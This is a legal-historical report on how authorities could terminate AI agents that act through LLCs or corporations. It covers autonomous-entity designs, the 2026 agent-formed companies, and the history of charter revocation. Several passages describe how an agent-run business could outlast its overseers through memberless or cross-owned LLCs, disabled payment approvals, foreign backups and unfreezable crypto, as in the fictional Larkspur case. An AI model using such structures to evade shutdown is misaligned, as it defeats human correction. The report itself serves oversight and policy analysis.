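# Legal mechanisms for terminating autonomous AI agents that act through legal entities

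## How an AI agent comes to act through a company, and what ending it would mean

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that pursues goals by taking actions with little human supervision. It can write to customers, buy services, run other programs and move money. To do business on any scale, it also needs a legal identity, which a company can supply. American company law arguably lets software run a company's affairs, and since May 2026 commercial services have let agents set up companies and open bank accounts for them. A court or regulator may want to stop such a business because it defrauds people or because nobody is in charge of it anymore. Governments have long ended companies by withdrawing their charters (the state grants that created them) or by dissolving them, after which a company may only settle its affairs. Terminating an AI agent goes further and means that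 the agent no longer runs or acts.

OpenClaw, an agent program, can act with little supervision. A user sets a goal through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The agent then wakes itself on a timer, checks its objectives and acts, often while the user sleeps, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*. The article compares this with the old law of agency, under which an authorised agent's acts bind the person who gave the authority. If a company gave the authority, the acts bind the company.

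### Entities, accounts and wallets

A legal entity is an organisation, such as a corporation, that the law lets own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Software is not a legal entity. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains that the law treats a program as mere property, so a program can neither own things nor legally bind people to carry out its decisions.

The limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible American legal entity whose owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. The law professor Bayern wrote in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that an LLC can have one person in charge or a structure as elaborate as the United States government. Someone forms an LLC by filing a short document with a state office. The company then usually gets an Employer Identification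 Number (EIN) from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and banks ask for that number before they open an account.

A bank account is a record of what the bank owes its customer. The bank makes each payment, so it can refuse to make one. Crypto tokens are entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and those computers accept any transfer that carries the right digital signature. A crypto wallet holds the secret key that produces the signature. Some people leave the key with an exchange, but the user of a self-held wallet keeps it and can transfer tokens without going through a firm. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and the company that issues it can often freeze it even in a self-held wallet. No issuer can freeze ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

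### How software can control an LLC

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, described a way to put software in control of an LLC in four steps:

1. A person, the founder, forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company takes whatever actions an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment belonging to the system, along with any intellectual property in it.
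4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The second step matters most legally. An operating agreement can make rights and duties depend on anything the parties can prove to a court, including a program's output. Businesses already pay owners by formulas that software computes and no human follows in detail, and the results are enforceable because the agreement adopts them. Bayern's agreement treats every business decision this way, so if the program outputs an order to rent a warehouse, the company has decided to rent it. The program doesn't need to be sophisticated, and Bayern's examples include an online broker of cloud computing and an algorithmic escrow agent.

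The fourth step leaves an LLC with no members, which is the part of Bayern's design that critics have challenged most. Matthew Scherer, who has responded to Bayern in a series of essays and an article, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left, and state statutes do set default time limits on companies without members. LoPucki also found Bayern's reading of those statutes questionable, but he accepts a second design of Bayern's. In that design, the founder forms two LLCs with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company has a member, so the rules on memberless companies don't apply, yet no human has a say in either. A third design keeps human members but removes their practical power, for example by requiring thousands of them to agree unanimously before they can change anything.

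Bayern also doubts that the question would often reach a court. Someone who sells a house to a software-run LLC has no particular reason to see its operating agreement, and could hardly demand the house back because software had controlled the buyer. This is a good argument about private parties, but it has less force against a government. Bayern accepts that such a company would still face outside regulation and that the state could seek its dissolution. The software would also need a way to hire a lawyer, or the company would lose lawsuits by failing to answer them.

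### Corporations and other forms

Corporations look like a harder case because a board of directors normally manages them, and Delaware requires directors to be human beings. Bayern thought that this ruled out an autonomous corporation. LoPucki replied that the board is optional, because Delaware's statute lets a corporation's founding certificate provide for another kind of management. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a 2016 certificate that had an LLC manage it instead of a board. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter, though a filing office's acceptance is weaker evidence than a court ruling.

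LoPucki calls an entity "algorithmic" if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation, and argued from the statutes that partnerships could probably take this form too. LoPucki found stricter rules in eight foreign jurisdictions: the Cayman Islands, the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone, the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Japan, India and Switzerland. All eight required an owner from the moment of formation, though that owner could be another company, and most required a human in some post. Only Switzerland and China appeared to give that person more independence than a hired representative who follows instructions. A 2026 Delaware proposal would go further than any of these laws by creating the Artificial Intelligence Company, an entity that an AI agent openly manages on behalf of a single member, according to its backers in Fortune (2026).

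The two scholars disagree about how much it matters to remove the last human controller. Bayern thinks it changes little, since software can already do nearly as much with one willing collaborator. LoPucki thinks it matters for termination, because without a human in control, a government has nobody to threaten with prison, and there are no friends or colleagues to apply pressure.

### Manfred and Meow

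In 2026 the idea of AI agents acting through companies moved from law reviews to products. ClawBank, developer Justice Conder's project to build financial tools for AI agents, announced on 1 May that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. JBizNews reported that ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC. According to statements in Griffin (2026), *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, Manfred had an EIN, an insured US bank account and a crypto wallet. Conder said the agent could already transact in more than 30 cryptocurrencies. It could not yet do the trading he had built it for, and TradeBytes (2026) gave the end of May as the hoped-for date.

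How far Manfred acted alone is less clear than the announcement implied. Under the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, every EIN application must name a responsible party who owns or controls the entity and manages its funds. Unless the applicant is a government body, that party must be a person. A stand-in with only limited authority during the company's formation does not qualify. An earlier IRS notice requires the person to have a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number, which software does not have. Banks must also identify the people who own or control a business customer.

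So either a person's name and tax number went on Manfred's form, or the form was inaccurate. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on a crypto vendor's blog, reached the same conclusion and added that any identity document the bank accepted probably belonged to a human. It also described ClawBank's public statement as ambiguous on these points. The blog Rentier Digital reported that Conder "filled a form" but did not make clear which one. Most likely, Manfred completed much of the paperwork and a person supplied the legal identity the company needed.

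Meow, a financial technology firm that offers accounts through partner banks, has been more open about the human's role. On 28 May 2026, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent could form an LLC, a corporation or a partnership in any US state, open a checking account for it and issue a company card, all in one conversation. A few days later, Arvanaghi (2026) wrote in *Business Banking Account for an LLC* that the identity check is the one step that needs a human, "by design, not by limitation." The agent sends the company's owner a link to Plaid, an identity-verification service, where the owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Meow then gives the agent an API key, which works as a program's password.

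With the default key, the agent can read balances and prepare payments, but a human must approve each payment. An owner who accepts the risk can turn off approval, and the agent then pays on its own. The owner can also revoke the key, which immediately ends the agent's access.

*Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, June 2026) describes how a person and an AI agent divided the work of setting up a Delaware LLC through Anthropic's AI model Claude. Crawford chose the type of entity, the state and the name, identified the owner, and passed the identity check on a phone. The agent filed the formation papers, applied for the EIN and submitted the bank application, which the partner bank's compliance staff or systems then reviewed. The agent later issued a card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sent a test invoice to a friend of Crawford's. This is a vendor's account of its own product. Meow is more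 cautious in *The One-Prompt Business*, where it acknowledges that fully automated LLC formation "doesn't exist yet."

Other arrangements also keep a human or a human's company as owner. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends a separate LLC for each agent, with the operator's own company as the parent. A similar service, which its host site ClawHub flags as suspicious, requires a human "sponsor" to own the LLC, while the operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* reports that some smaller banks give agents access to accounts, while JPMorgan restricts it for consumer accounts.

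None of the 2026 cases appears to involve a zero-member LLC. But the human owner matters most at the start, and passing an identity check does not oblige anyone to keep watching. If an owner turns off payment approvals and later dies, disappears or loses interest, the company still has a member on paper but in practice runs much as Bayern's memberless LLC would.

### Four targets of a legal order

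According to LoPucki, a business run by an algorithm needs a legal entity, the algorithm, a computer, internet access and the ability to pay for them. An authority that wants to stop the business can target four things, which overlap with that list.

Ending the agent can involve four targets. The first is the legal entity, which exists because a state recognises it, and the state can withdraw that recognition without help from the agent or its owner. The second is the money, which is harder to reach because an order must be directed at someone able to block a payment, such as a bank or a stablecoin issuer. The third is the company's accounts and credentials, which include logins, API keys, payment cards and subscriptions to AI models. The firm that issued each of these can cancel it. The fourth is the software, both the program running on a machine and any stored copy from which it could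 restart.

Dissolving a company limits what it may lawfully do but does not directly shut down the AI agent acting through it. The servers keep running as long as somebody pays for them, and an API key works until its issuer revokes it. The Ethereum network will still accept a valid signature from a dissolved company's wallet because the network does not check company registers.

Dissolving the company can have large indirect effects. A bank that learns of the dissolution may restrict the account. Whoever winds up the company (collects its assets, pays its debts and distributes the rest) may also gain control of the software, especially under Bayern's design, in which the company owns the system's equipment. That requires someone to do the job and have the passwords. Losing the company also limits what the program can do. In LoPucki's analysis, a program without an entity might still collect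 a ransom in bitcoin, but it could not lease property, open a bank account or sue. However, if copies of the business exist in three jurisdictions, revoking one company's charter does not change the status of the other two.

### An invented example: Larkspur LLC

An AI agent runs Larkspur LLC, a fictional Delaware company, and sends fraudulent invoices to other businesses. The company's only member, a human, has stopped responding to messages. The table lists what Larkspur has and who could act on it.

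| Target | What Larkspur has | Who could carry out an order |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One Delaware LLC with one unresponsive member | The state of Delaware |
| Money | $30,000 in a bank | The bank |
| | $50,000 in a freezable stablecoin, in a self-held wallet | The stablecoin's issuer |
| | $20,000 in ether, in a self-held wallet | Whoever has the secret key |
| Accounts and credentials | Logins for its bank, email and cloud services | The firms that provide them |
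| Running software | Servers at two cloud firms, for $2,000 a month in total | The two cloud firms |
| | A backup copy with a third cloud firm, abroad | The third firm |

Larkspur's $100,000 would pay for its servers for 50 months, even if it never collected another invoice. A freeze on the bank account would leave enough for 35 months. If the stablecoin issuer froze its tokens too, the ether alone would cover ten months, as long as its price held and the agent could find a way to pay a hosting firm with it.

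## How states took charters away: procedure, enforcement and frequency

In the nineteenth century, American states revoked charters mainly through court procedures inherited from England. A state that won outright could end the corporation, which New York's highest court called "corporate death" in 1890. But the people behind the corporation could still act, and in the best-known cases they soon put the same business into another company.

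### Scire facias and quo warranto

The two old procedures took their names from writs, the formal court orders that opened a case. Scire facias, Latin for "that you cause to know," required the holder of a government grant, such as a charter, to explain why a court should not cancel it. Quo warranto, "by what authority," required a person or body to prove its right to an office or a franchise. A franchise was a privilege that only the government could grant, such as the right to act as a corporation.

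In theory, the choice of writ depended on what was wrong with the corporation. The English judge William Ashhurst wrote in 1789 that scire facias suited a lawfully formed body that had abused its powers, while quo warranto suited a body that acted as a corporation but could not legally do so because of "some defect in their constitution." American judges found this division hard to apply. In *State v. Bank of Charleston* (1842), a Supreme Court of South Carolina case, Judge Harper admitted that he did not really understand what the defect might be. He found that the standard authorities all allowed quo warranto for abuse as well, and it became the usual American remedy.

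Quo warranto is much older than the business corporation. *A Treatise on Extraordinary Legal Remedies* (High, 1896) traces the earliest recorded case to 1198, when a churchman had to show by what right he held his church. English kings later used the procedure against barons and towns. Under Charles II and James II, the Crown brought at least 81 cases against municipal corporations, and it held the City of London's privileges for about four years before restoring them in 1688. *Corporate America* (Bowie, 2018) reports that the Crown also dissolved the Massachusetts Bay Company, which governed the colony, in 1684. The Crown first tried quo warranto but switched to scire facias because it had trouble serving the papers across the Atlantic.

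By the nineteenth century, most states used an information in the nature of quo warranto, a newer form than the ancient writ of quo warranto. It had begun as a criminal accusation but had become a civil case in all but name. Arkansas still used the ancient writ in the 1840s. New York replaced both the writ and the information with an ordinary civil action, and Minnesota did much the same in a statute headed *Actions to Vacate Charters and Letters Patent*. Lawyers often still called all of these cases quo warranto.

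### How a case ran

The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, normally brought the case. Voters in most states elected the attorney general separately from the governor. This independence helped attorneys general sue large companies without explicit orders from a legislature, according to *Litigating the "Public Interest" in the Gilded Age* (Nolette, 2012).

Customers and competitors usually could not end a company themselves. In *Rice v. National Bank of the Commonwealth* (1879), a Massachusetts court ruled that private individuals could not force a company to forfeit its charter. Some states let a private person, called a relator, start a case if certain conditions were met. In Missouri, a relator needed the attorney general's approval, the court's permission and a special interest in the matter, according to *Quo Warranto in Missouri*, a 1972 law review note.

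The state also had to choose whom to sue. Suing the company might seem to concede that it lawfully existed, as the City of London's lawyer objected in the 1680s. In *New Orleans Debenture Redemption Co. v. Louisiana* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state to sue the company without naming its officers or shareholders. That helps a state act against a company whose human controllers it can't identify, though someone must still receive the court papers.

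Next, the state had to prove a ground for forfeiture. Non-use meant the company had stopped doing what its charter required, and misuse meant it had abused or neglected its powers. In *The State vs. The Real Estate Bank*, Justice Lacy of the Arkansas Supreme Court added that misuse had to harm the public in some way. Acts beyond the charter, which lawyers call ultra vires, were often easier to prove. Lamoreaux (2023), in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*, explains that states suing monopolies only had to show that a company had broken the terms of its charter, not how far it had restrained trade.

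A company could also forfeit its charter by putting itself beyond the reach of the state's courts and inspectors. In *State ex rel. Attorney Gen. v. Milwaukee, Lake Shore & W. Ry* (1878), Wisconsin alleged that a railway kept its main office, books and senior officers in New York. A creditor trying to seize shares in the railway had found nobody in Wisconsin who could say who owned them. No statute then in force specifically required the railway to keep its office in the state, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that it had a duty to stay within reach of the state's courts and inspectors, and that neglecting this duty justified forfeiture. The court ruled on whether the state's allegations, if true, were enough, so the decision does not by itself show that the railway lost its charter. The same reasoning could apply to a company with no one in the state who can answer for it.

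Even when a state proved a ground for taking a charter away, it could lose if it had waived that ground. The Bank of Charleston stopped redeeming its notes in coin in 1837, which South Carolina treated as misuse. Two years later, the legislature passed an act letting the bank's directors choose when shareholders would pay a final instalment of fifty dollars. The Supreme Court of South Carolina reasoned that the legislature could not give a corporation new powers and also treat its charter as forfeited, so the bank kept its charter. In a New York turnpike case, *People ex rel. M'Kinch v. Directors of Bristol & Rensselaerville Turnpike Road*, a judge thought an official certificate stopped the state from relying on earlier defects. High found that delay alone did not usually bar the state, but that courts sometimes refused to hear a case after officials had tolerated a company's conduct for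 years.

Until the state won a judgment, the corporation existed in fact and its contracts were valid. If the state won, the court usually either ordered the defendant to stop exercising the franchise, a judgment called ouster, or seized the franchise for the state. Judges could also choose a milder remedy. *Quo Warranto in Missouri* describes cases in which a company faced ouster only if it failed to pay a fine, and partial ouster, in which a company lost one usurped power but kept its charter. In 1937, for example, the Missouri Supreme Court ordered a debt-collection company to stop practising law but let it continue its lawful business.

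### Property, debts and pending suits

Under the old English rule, when a corporation was dissolved, its land went back to whoever had given it, or to that person's heirs. Debts owed to and by the corporation disappeared, and its pending lawsuits ended because one of the parties no longer existed. This may have been tolerable for a charity supported by donated land, but if a bank had been dissolved this way, its depositors would have lost their money and its borrowers would have been freed from their loans.

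American legislatures and courts moved away from the rule during the nineteenth century. In *Curran v. Arkansas* (1853), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Arkansas could not put the assets of its own failed bank out of creditors' reach. A few years later, in *Bacon v. Robertson*, the Court considered a Mississippi bank that had lost its charter in a quo warranto case. A trustee had collected the debts owed to the bank and paid its creditors, and the Court held that the shareholders were entitled to what was left.

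State statutes increasingly gave this work to a receiver, a person a court appoints to take control of an entity's property. The receiver could continue the company's lawsuits, sell its assets and pay its creditors before its owners.

A Louisiana case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1901 shows how completely a court could shut down a corporation. The New Orleans Debenture Redemption Company took monthly payments from customers and promised them a 50 percent profit, but it could probably pay only if enough other customers missed payments and lost their money. The trial judge found the business unlawful, declared the charter void and barred the company from removing assets from the state, collecting further instalments or ever again acting as a corporation.

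The governor then appointed August Benedict as liquidator, a role much like a receiver's. Benedict posted a $10,000 bond, and the trial court ordered the company's officers to hand over its assets and books. Louisiana's supreme court upheld the revocation but did not decide whether the governor, a court or the interested parties should choose the person to wind up the company.

### The Real Estate Bank of Arkansas

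The Real Estate Bank of Arkansas lost its charter only after it had transferred its property to trustees for the benefit of its creditors, in April 1842. It had stopped redeeming its notes in coin in late 1839. After the transfer, the attorney general asked the state supreme court to seize the bank's franchises and gave seven reasons. Lacy ruled on them in *The State vs. The Real Estate Bank*.

| The state's ground | The court's answer |
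|---|---|
| The bank had refused to pay coin since 1839 | Not enough: the charter set its own penalty of 10 percent a year, and the state had waived the point |
| The bank had been insolvent since April 1842 | Not enough as pleaded, although long and hopeless insolvency would be |
| The bank had given its assets to trustees | Sufficient |
| The bank had sold 500 state bonds below face value | The state had waived it |
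| The bank had pledged state bonds as security | The state had waived it |
| The bank had stopped paying interest on state bonds | An ordinary breach, with ordinary remedies |
| The bank had stopped using its powers | Not enough to prove that it had surrendered its charter |

The waiver arose because the state had borrowed from the bank. In 1840 the legislature authorised the governor to borrow up to $50,000, and the state took $38,000 in 1841. It was common knowledge by then that the bank was refusing to pay coin, and the state had directors on the bank's board. Lacy compared the state to a landlord who accepts rent after a tenant has broken the lease and so loses the right to evict for that breach.

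The transfer to trustees was different because it left the bank unable to do any banking. The bank's lawyers conceded that this ground was legally valid and did not contest the facts. The court pronounced judgment of seizure, and the bank's corporate existence ended.

The judgment did not give the state the bank's money. The trustees kept control of the assets for years, until a court appointed a receiver for them in 1855. Arkansas also argued for decades over bonds that the bank had passed to a New York firm, until voters amended the state constitution in the 1880s to forbid payment. A company that expects to lose its charter can likewise move its assets first, and the state may then need a separate case against whoever holds them.

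### The sugar trust

After the Civil War, the most prominent targets were trusts, combinations of competing companies under one group of managers. Many states barred corporations from owning shares in other corporations, and mergers were difficult. Lamoreaux describes how Standard Oil's lawyers got around these limits. Shareholders of each company gave their shares to a common board of trustees in exchange for trust certificates. The trustees then controlled all the companies, which stayed legally separate.

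Sugar refiners copied the arrangement in 1887. The North River Sugar Refining Company, a New York corporation, joined their trust, and its refinery closed soon after. New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the company, and the trial court ruled for the state in 1889. The company argued that it had done nothing wrong because its shareholders, not the company, had made the trust agreement.

In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Company*, decided in June 1890, the New York Court of Appeals rejected this defence. All the shareholders had acted together to transfer control, so the court treated the transfer as the company's own act. The company had given up its independence and joined what amounted to a partnership of corporations, which its charter did not allow. That was enough to uphold the dissolution, so the court did not decide whether the trust was an illegal monopoly.

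The decision threatened every New York company in the trust but dissolved only one, which had already stopped refining. In January 1891, the trust's managers replaced it with the American Sugar Refining Company, a single New Jersey corporation formed under that state's permissive law. Certificate holders exchanged their certificates for its shares. By 1892, after buying its main Philadelphia competitors, the new company controlled nearly all American sugar refining, so the combination was larger than it had been when New York won its case.

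### Standard Oil in Ohio

Ohio's case against Standard Oil ended in a milder formal penalty than the North River case. David Watson, the state's attorney general, sued the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1890 over the 1882 trust agreement and asked the Ohio Supreme Court to revoke the company's charter. The company argued, as North River had without success, that its shareholders had acted for themselves. The court rejected this defence and ruled in March 1892 that the company had let outside trustees control it to create a monopoly.

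The court did not revoke the charter, however, because an Ohio statute gave the state five years from the wrongful act to seek forfeiture, and Watson had sued too late. The state had longer to challenge a power that the company was wrongly exercising, so the court ousted Standard only from the power to take part in the trust, and the company kept its refineries.

The trustees announced the end of the trust within weeks. Holders could swap their certificates for shares in the separate oil companies, and the largest holders, including John D. Rockefeller, did. Many small holders did not, because they would have received awkward fractions of shares in about twenty companies. About half of the certificates remained outstanding for years, and the former trustees stayed on as liquidators and kept coordinating the businesses.

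In 1897, a later attorney general, Frank Monnett, asked the court to punish Standard for contempt because it had not carried out the 1892 order. Hearings followed, and Standard was accused of burning its books, but the case ended without a penalty. In 1899, Standard reorganised under a New Jersey holding company (a company that owns shares in other companies) and no longer needed the trust. Lamoreaux concludes that Standard evaded the Ohio order. The combination lasted until 1911, when the U.S. Supreme Court ordered its breakup under federal antitrust law.

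The Ohio order relied on the people who wanted to keep the business to dismantle it. The court appointed no receiver and set no effective check on their progress, and no one brought the contempt case for five years.

### Waters-Pierce in Texas

Texas could not dissolve the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, because it was a Missouri corporation. Texas could only cancel its permit to do business in the state. Waters-Pierce sold most of the oil in Texas, and Standard Oil held a majority of its shares. In 1897, Texas won a judgment cancelling the permit because the company had made merchants promise to buy only from it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment in March 1900.

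Henry Clay Pierce, the company's president, dissolved the old corporation and formed a new one in Missouri in May 1900, with the same name and business. Pierce swore that the new company had no connection to any trust. Joseph Bailey, a Texas congressman, helped Pierce approach state officials, and Texas issued a new permit on 31 May, less than three months after the Supreme Court's decision.

Pierce's statement was false. In 1906, evidence in a Missouri case against Standard Oil showed that Standard still secretly owned most of the shares, held in another person's name. Texas sued again, and in June 1907 a jury in Austin found against the company. The court cancelled the second permit and imposed penalties of $1,623,900. After the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this judgment in January 1909, Waters-Pierce paid more than $1.8 million, including interest.

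The second case hurt the company far more than the first because it cost a lot of money and a receiver took charge of the Texas property. But a buyer linked to Pierce acquired the property, and the Pierce-Fordyce Oil Association continued to sell oil in Texas.

The journalist Herbert Casson wrote in 1908 that laws like those of Texas had made the trust "an outlaw with a bounty upon its head," as Lamoreaux recounts. That description fits the penalties better than the cancelled permits. In 1900, Texas officials accepted a sworn statement about ownership from the person with the most to gain, and only a case in another state exposed the truth.

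### How often states revoked charters

No reliable national total of charter revocations exists. The best partial figure comes from Nolette, who searched a legal database and found about 400 quo warranto cases against corporations in state courts between 1865 and 1915, or about eight a year nationwide.

The figure counts cases rather than revocations, so it includes cases that the state lost and cases that ended in a fine or partial ouster. The database held only appellate decisions, so the figure omits cases that settled or that nobody appealed. A small company that never answered the state's suit could lose its charter without being counted. The true number of revocations could therefore be higher or lower than 400.

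The total also does not separate business corporations, banks and turnpikes, or show completed revocations by state and legal ground. The opinions give a rough idea of how the targets changed. Lacy's decision in Arkansas relied heavily on earlier New York cases about banks and turnpikes, while the famous cases after 1880 concerned industrial trusts. Lamoreaux found that quo warranto suits against companies in trusts usually succeeded, though the state won the Ohio case without dissolving the company. She also found that enforcement faded mainly in the eastern states where most of the trusts had their headquarters, and lasted longer in the West, where farmers had more political influence.

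Counts of all quo warranto cases are even less useful, because most had nothing to do with business. *Quo Warranto and the Borough Office Holder, 1700–1792* (Capper, McCormick and Dawson, 2025) describes hundreds of English prosecutions aimed at removing town officers from the parliamentary electoral register. High wrote in 1896 that disputes over public offices accounted for more cases in the United States than all other uses combined.

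Revocation was rare compared with the number of corporations. *From Special Privilege to General Utility* (Hamill, 1999) documents 19,998 special charters, each granted by an individual act of a legislature, between 1875 and 1996. Legislatures issued far fewer after about 1920. The count excludes companies formed under general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met the conditions form a corporation. Even without those companies, the count is about fifty times Nolette's number of quo warranto cases, although the periods only partly overlap.

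Courts could dissolve a corporation for abusing its charter, and judges took that penalty seriously. But Lacy wrote that courts "will always lean against a forfeiture," and the waiver rules and partial ousters gave judges several ways to avoid one. Campaigners such as Reclaim Democracy, which favours stricter control of corporations, sometimes give a different impression by contrasting modern fines with an earlier period when the penalty for abusing a charter was dissolution.

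States also had less drastic ways to stop a particular kind of conduct. Nolette found 106 public nuisance prosecutions of railways by attorneys general over the same fifty years, and the states won just over 60 percent of them. The states typically sought an injunction (a court order to stop doing something), which left the railway in existence. No comparable figure exists for how often attempts to revoke charters succeeded.

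The threat of revocation may have had more effect than the number of revocations suggests. Lamoreaux notes that mid-nineteenth-century states had almost no officials checking whether corporations obeyed their charters, because lawmakers expected the risk of dissolution and personal liability to deter violations. This deterrent was less effective against the trusts, whose lawyers found structures that the charters' drafters had not anticipated. States then had to pass new laws and pay people to enforce them.

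## Why charter revocation became rare

American courts revoked few charters for wrongdoing after the middle of the twentieth century, although nearly every state kept the power to revoke them. *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright* (Hall 2026) places the peak of quo warranto in the 1890s and its decline in the 1930s and 1940s. Lamoreaux found that enforcement against trusts had weakened earlier in the East. These dates are approximate because Nolette's count of cases stops at 1915, but they are precise enough to rule out some of the usual explanations, which range from changes in company law to prosecutors' fear of destroying jobs.

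### General incorporation

In the early United States, founders had to persuade a legislature to pass an act creating their corporation. Lawmakers asked whether the company would serve the public, and the act could cap its capital, list its permitted activities and fix the number and duties of its directors. By Hall's count, 16 jurisdictions had created only 319 corporations by 1800. General incorporation laws let founders incorporate by making a filing instead. *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges* (Butler 1985) describes how incorporation, once a privilege for a few, had become available to everyone by the end of the nineteenth century.

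The change made close supervision impractical. Legislatures could no longer approve every charter individually, let alone oversee every company, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Charters, States and Reformers*. Corporations filed nearly 4.5 million federal tax returns in 1996, so even if the number of revocations had held steady, they would have affected only a tiny share of companies by then.

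General incorporation laws poorly explain when revocation became rare. Hamill found that more than 90 percent of states had such laws by 1875, well before revocation reached its peak. Most states also kept granting special charters after passing these laws, some for more than fifty years. Courts still revoked charters under general incorporation, but owners could escape the penalty more easily because someone who lost one company could form another by filing papers.

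### Dartmouth College and the reserved power

In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the college's 1769 royal charter was a contract, which New Hampshire's legislature could not rewrite on its own. The decision restrained legislatures, but state courts continued to revoke charters for misuse, as the Arkansas court did with the Real Estate Bank's in the 1840s. Hall therefore overstates the decision's effect in treating it as an attempt to suppress the states' power to revoke charters.

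States also got around the decision by reserving, in new charters, statutes and constitutions, a right to amend or repeal what they had granted. An 1828 New York statute made all later charters subject to alteration, suspension and repeal. The U.S. Supreme Court later relied on that statute to rule against a company's private shareholders in a dispute over its board. An 1851 act had let the shareholders choose nine directors and a city choose four. After an 1867 act changed the arrangement, the shareholders still elected nine, arguing that the 1851 act was a contract.

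States still have the power to revoke charters, so a lack of legal authority explains very little of the decline. Hall cites a 1995 survey that found revocation statutes in 49 states and the District of Columbia. In May 2026, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* restated that a corporation's existence remains "subject to complete withdrawal at any time."

### New Jersey and Delaware

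New Jersey began loosening its rules on directors in 1875, and a series of laws starting in 1888 let corporations own shares in other corporations. A holding company could then do lawfully what the trusts had done through trustees, and the sugar and oil combinations moved to New Jersey.

*New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) explains New Jersey's policy as a trade in which the state offered permissive corporate law and collected incorporation fees and franchise taxes, which companies pay for the right to exist as corporations. The number of very large New Jersey companies rose sharply around 1899, during a national wave of mergers. The SEC Historical Society reports that New Jersey earned so much from corporations that it needed no other revenue.

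Delaware later took New Jersey's place, which Grandy connects to changes in New Jersey's economy. Hall reports that Delaware now has more than 2 million registered entities, including about two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

This competition weakened revocation because a strict state could only expel an outside company, as Texas did with Waters-Pierce. New Jersey could have dissolved its own companies but had a financial reason not to. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt, Taft and Wilson all supported a federal incorporation law, which could have put large companies under a single authority, but Congress never passed one.

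The timing of charter competition fits the early decline in revocations in the East well, but the evidence is circumstantial. Grandy's account explains why companies chose New Jersey, not why attorneys general stopped suing. Charter competition also mattered most for large companies operating in several states. Local dairies and savings companies had less reason to move, yet states eventually stopped revoking their charters too.

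Bowie describes how Massachusetts, after losing corporations to neighbouring states, responded by beginning to limit what any corporation could do there, wherever it was chartered. A state that regulates conduct this way has less need to revoke charters.

### Broad purpose clauses

Nineteenth-century charters gave prosecutors a convenient standard. A Massachusetts law, for example, required each corporation to have a single, specific purpose and capital between $5,000 and $1 million. A company that entered another business had plainly broken its charter.

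In the twentieth century, legislatures increasingly let companies state their purposes in general terms. Hawaii's statute now gives a corporation the purpose of "engaging in any lawful business" unless its founding document states a narrower one. Under the same statute, usually only a shareholder, the company itself or the attorney general can argue that the company lacked the power to act. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* describes periods when attention to these clauses waned.

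Broad purpose clauses removed one of the easiest grounds for revocation, but they still did not cover illegal business. States could also set limits by statute. Congress set one for Puerto Rico, barring agricultural corporations there from controlling more than 500 acres. Puerto Rico sued a corporation that owned 12,188 acres, and in *Puerto Rico v. Rubert Hermanos, Inc.* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's dissolution without evidence of harm to any particular person.

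Legislatures can still narrow corporate powers, as Hawaii did in 2026. Under its new law, corporations will have no power to spend money on elections or ballot measures from July 2027. According to the National Law Review, a company that does so will lose its corporate status "as a matter of law," although the state has yet to write the procedures for forfeiture and reinstatement.

### Regulators and milder remedies

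Hall connects the decline in charter revocations during the 1930s and 1940s to the growth of federal regulation. In *United States v. E. C. Knight* (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court expected states to use their power over corporations against monopolies within their borders. The Court also struck down some state actions that affected interstate commerce. During the Depression it began to accept much wider federal authority, and federal agencies could then punish a company for its conduct while leaving its charter in place. Volkswagen's settlement over cheating on emissions tests cost the company nearly $15 billion but left it in business.

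State judges were also choosing narrower orders, as several of the cases in Hall's survey show.

| Year and place | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1900, Ohio | Coloured margarine to look like butter and refused entry to inspectors | Charter revoked; trustees wound up the business |
| 1901, Ohio | Issued illegal savings certificates | Charter revoked |
| 1927, Pennsylvania | Charged admission to a Sunday baseball game | Company survived with a reprimand |
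| 1936, Ohio | Practised optometry unlawfully | Barred from optometry only |
| 1942, Puerto Rico | Owned too much land | Charter revoked; receiver appointed |
| 1947, Oregon | Practised optometry unlawfully | Injunction; charter kept |
| 1988, Ohio | Filed incorporation papers with two forged signatures | Charter revoked |

These cases show that judges had a real choice of remedy. In 1900, the Ohio court rejected the argument that criminal penalties were enough, because a small fine would not deter a rich company. In 1947, the Oregon court pointed out that its statute did not require revocation and issued an injunction instead. The facts of the cases differed, though. The Ohio court called the margarine company's violations "persistent, defiant, and flagrant," while the optical companies could stop practising optometry and still sell goods. Hall also chose the cases as illustrations, so they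 cannot show how often courts preferred each remedy.

England made a similar change in 1938, when it replaced quo warranto with injunctions. Partial remedies had existed much earlier, as Ohio's 1892 order against Standard Oil showed, so their invention cannot explain the decline. In the 1930s, more agencies became able to use other penalties, so regulation best explains the broader fall in revocations.

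### Arthur Andersen and the fear of harm

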